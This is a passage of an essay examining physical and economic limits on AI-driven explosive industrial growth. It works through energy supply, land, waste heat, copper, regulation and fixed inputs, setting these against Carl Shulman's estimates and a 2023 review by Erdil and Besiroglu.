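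Present chips are far less efficient. An H100, including its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 1,750 watts, so a million watts would power about 570. If one H100 can do as much calculation as a brain, as Shulman assumes, chips would have to become about 88 times as efficient to reach his figure. At the recent rate of improvement, 40 per cent a year, this would take about 13 years.

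Land could become scarce well before sunlight does. A present-day solar site with batteries needs about 150 square kilometres for each gigawatt of steady power. At that rate, supplying a million watts per person would take 1.2 billion square kilometres, more than twice the Earth's entire surface. Panels that turned 40 per cent of the sunlight reaching them into electricity would still need about a fifth of the planet's surface, and much of that would have to be at sea.

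Nuclear reactors would need little land, but all the energy they produced would end up as extra heat. Eight billion people using a million watts each would release about 16 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly four times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Shulman expects industry to move into space once it reaches these limits, since the rest of the solar system could supply and dissipate about 2 billion times as much energy.

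Metals may also run short sooner than his estimate implies. S&P Global says a humanoid robot typically contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper, so ten thousand robots per person would contain 40 to 80 tonnes per person. The world now uses about 3.5 kilograms per person a year, and at that rate the copper would take more than 11,000 years to produce. The robots would have to be smaller or use much more aluminium, which is abundant in ordinary rock.

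None of these planetary limits is likely to affect AI research soon. Solar farms like today's, covering 1 per cent of the world's land, could supply about 10,000 gigawatts, more than 300 times the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025. Even if AI's power demand grew 1.8-fold a year, it would take about ten years to reach that level.

### Objections to explosive industrial growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers nine arguments that AI won't raise economic growth to about ten times today's rate. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive and that such growth is plausible if AI can do most human work, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. It leaves open, among other questions, how strictly governments would regulate AI and whether physical bottlenecks would hold back production.

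Some bottlenecks are slow processes, such as the curing of concrete. Shulman replies that construction a thousand times as fast is not absurd if robots outnumber the present workforce a thousand to one, since each can then build at an ordinary pace. This answers doubts about the total amount of construction, but not about steps that must happen in sequence, as in a chip factory. Mines may depend less on such sequences. If much of the 17 years is spent on permits, finance and negotiations rather than digging, robots and willing governments could shorten it considerably.

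Regulation could prevent growth that is technically possible. Most Americans already oppose a data centre near their home, and robot mines and factories would need far more land. Shulman expects some governments to allow them anyway, because the rewards would be so large. If the United States refused to permit an industry that could multiply incomes a hundredfold, the United Arab Emirates might accept it. Other countries would then be under pressure to follow, partly because they would fear falling behind militarily.

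This argument is more convincing for factories than for raw materials. A company can choose where to build a robot factory, but Latin America mines about 40 per cent of the world's copper, and China produces nearly all the gallium. A small country that welcomed the new industry would still have to buy metals from countries that might restrict their exports, especially if they feared its military power. It could look for substitutes or open its own mines and refineries, but either would delay the growth that was supposed to make it powerful.

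Economists' main theoretical doubt is about inputs that nobody can increase, such as land. Suppose these inputs have a weight of 10 per cent in production and machines supply everything else. The outcome depends on how easily machines can replace the fixed inputs, just as the effect of extra researchers depends on how easily labour can replace compute:

| Number of machines, compared with today | Output if the elasticity of substitution is 1 | Output if it is 0.5 |
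|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 7.9 times | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 501 times | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 10 times |

In the first case, a thousandfold increase in machines halves each machine's productivity, so growth slows but continues. In the second case, output can never exceed ten times today's level, even though fixed inputs start with only a tenth of the weight.

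Shulman replies that few inputs are completely fixed. Miners can work poorer ores, builders can use the sea and eventually space, and better technology can get more from the same land. If so, output can rise well above the ceiling in the last column. But each replacement takes time to develop, and growth can stall in the meantime.

If robots did the mining and building, competition would push the price of that work down towards the cost of the robots and their energy, and the owners of scarce inputs would receive a growing share of income. Shulman expects existing machinery to lose value relative to natural resources and the legal right to use them. A laboratory would then pay little for labour of any kind, but it might pay a great deal for a copper deposit, a site for solar panels or a permit to release heat.
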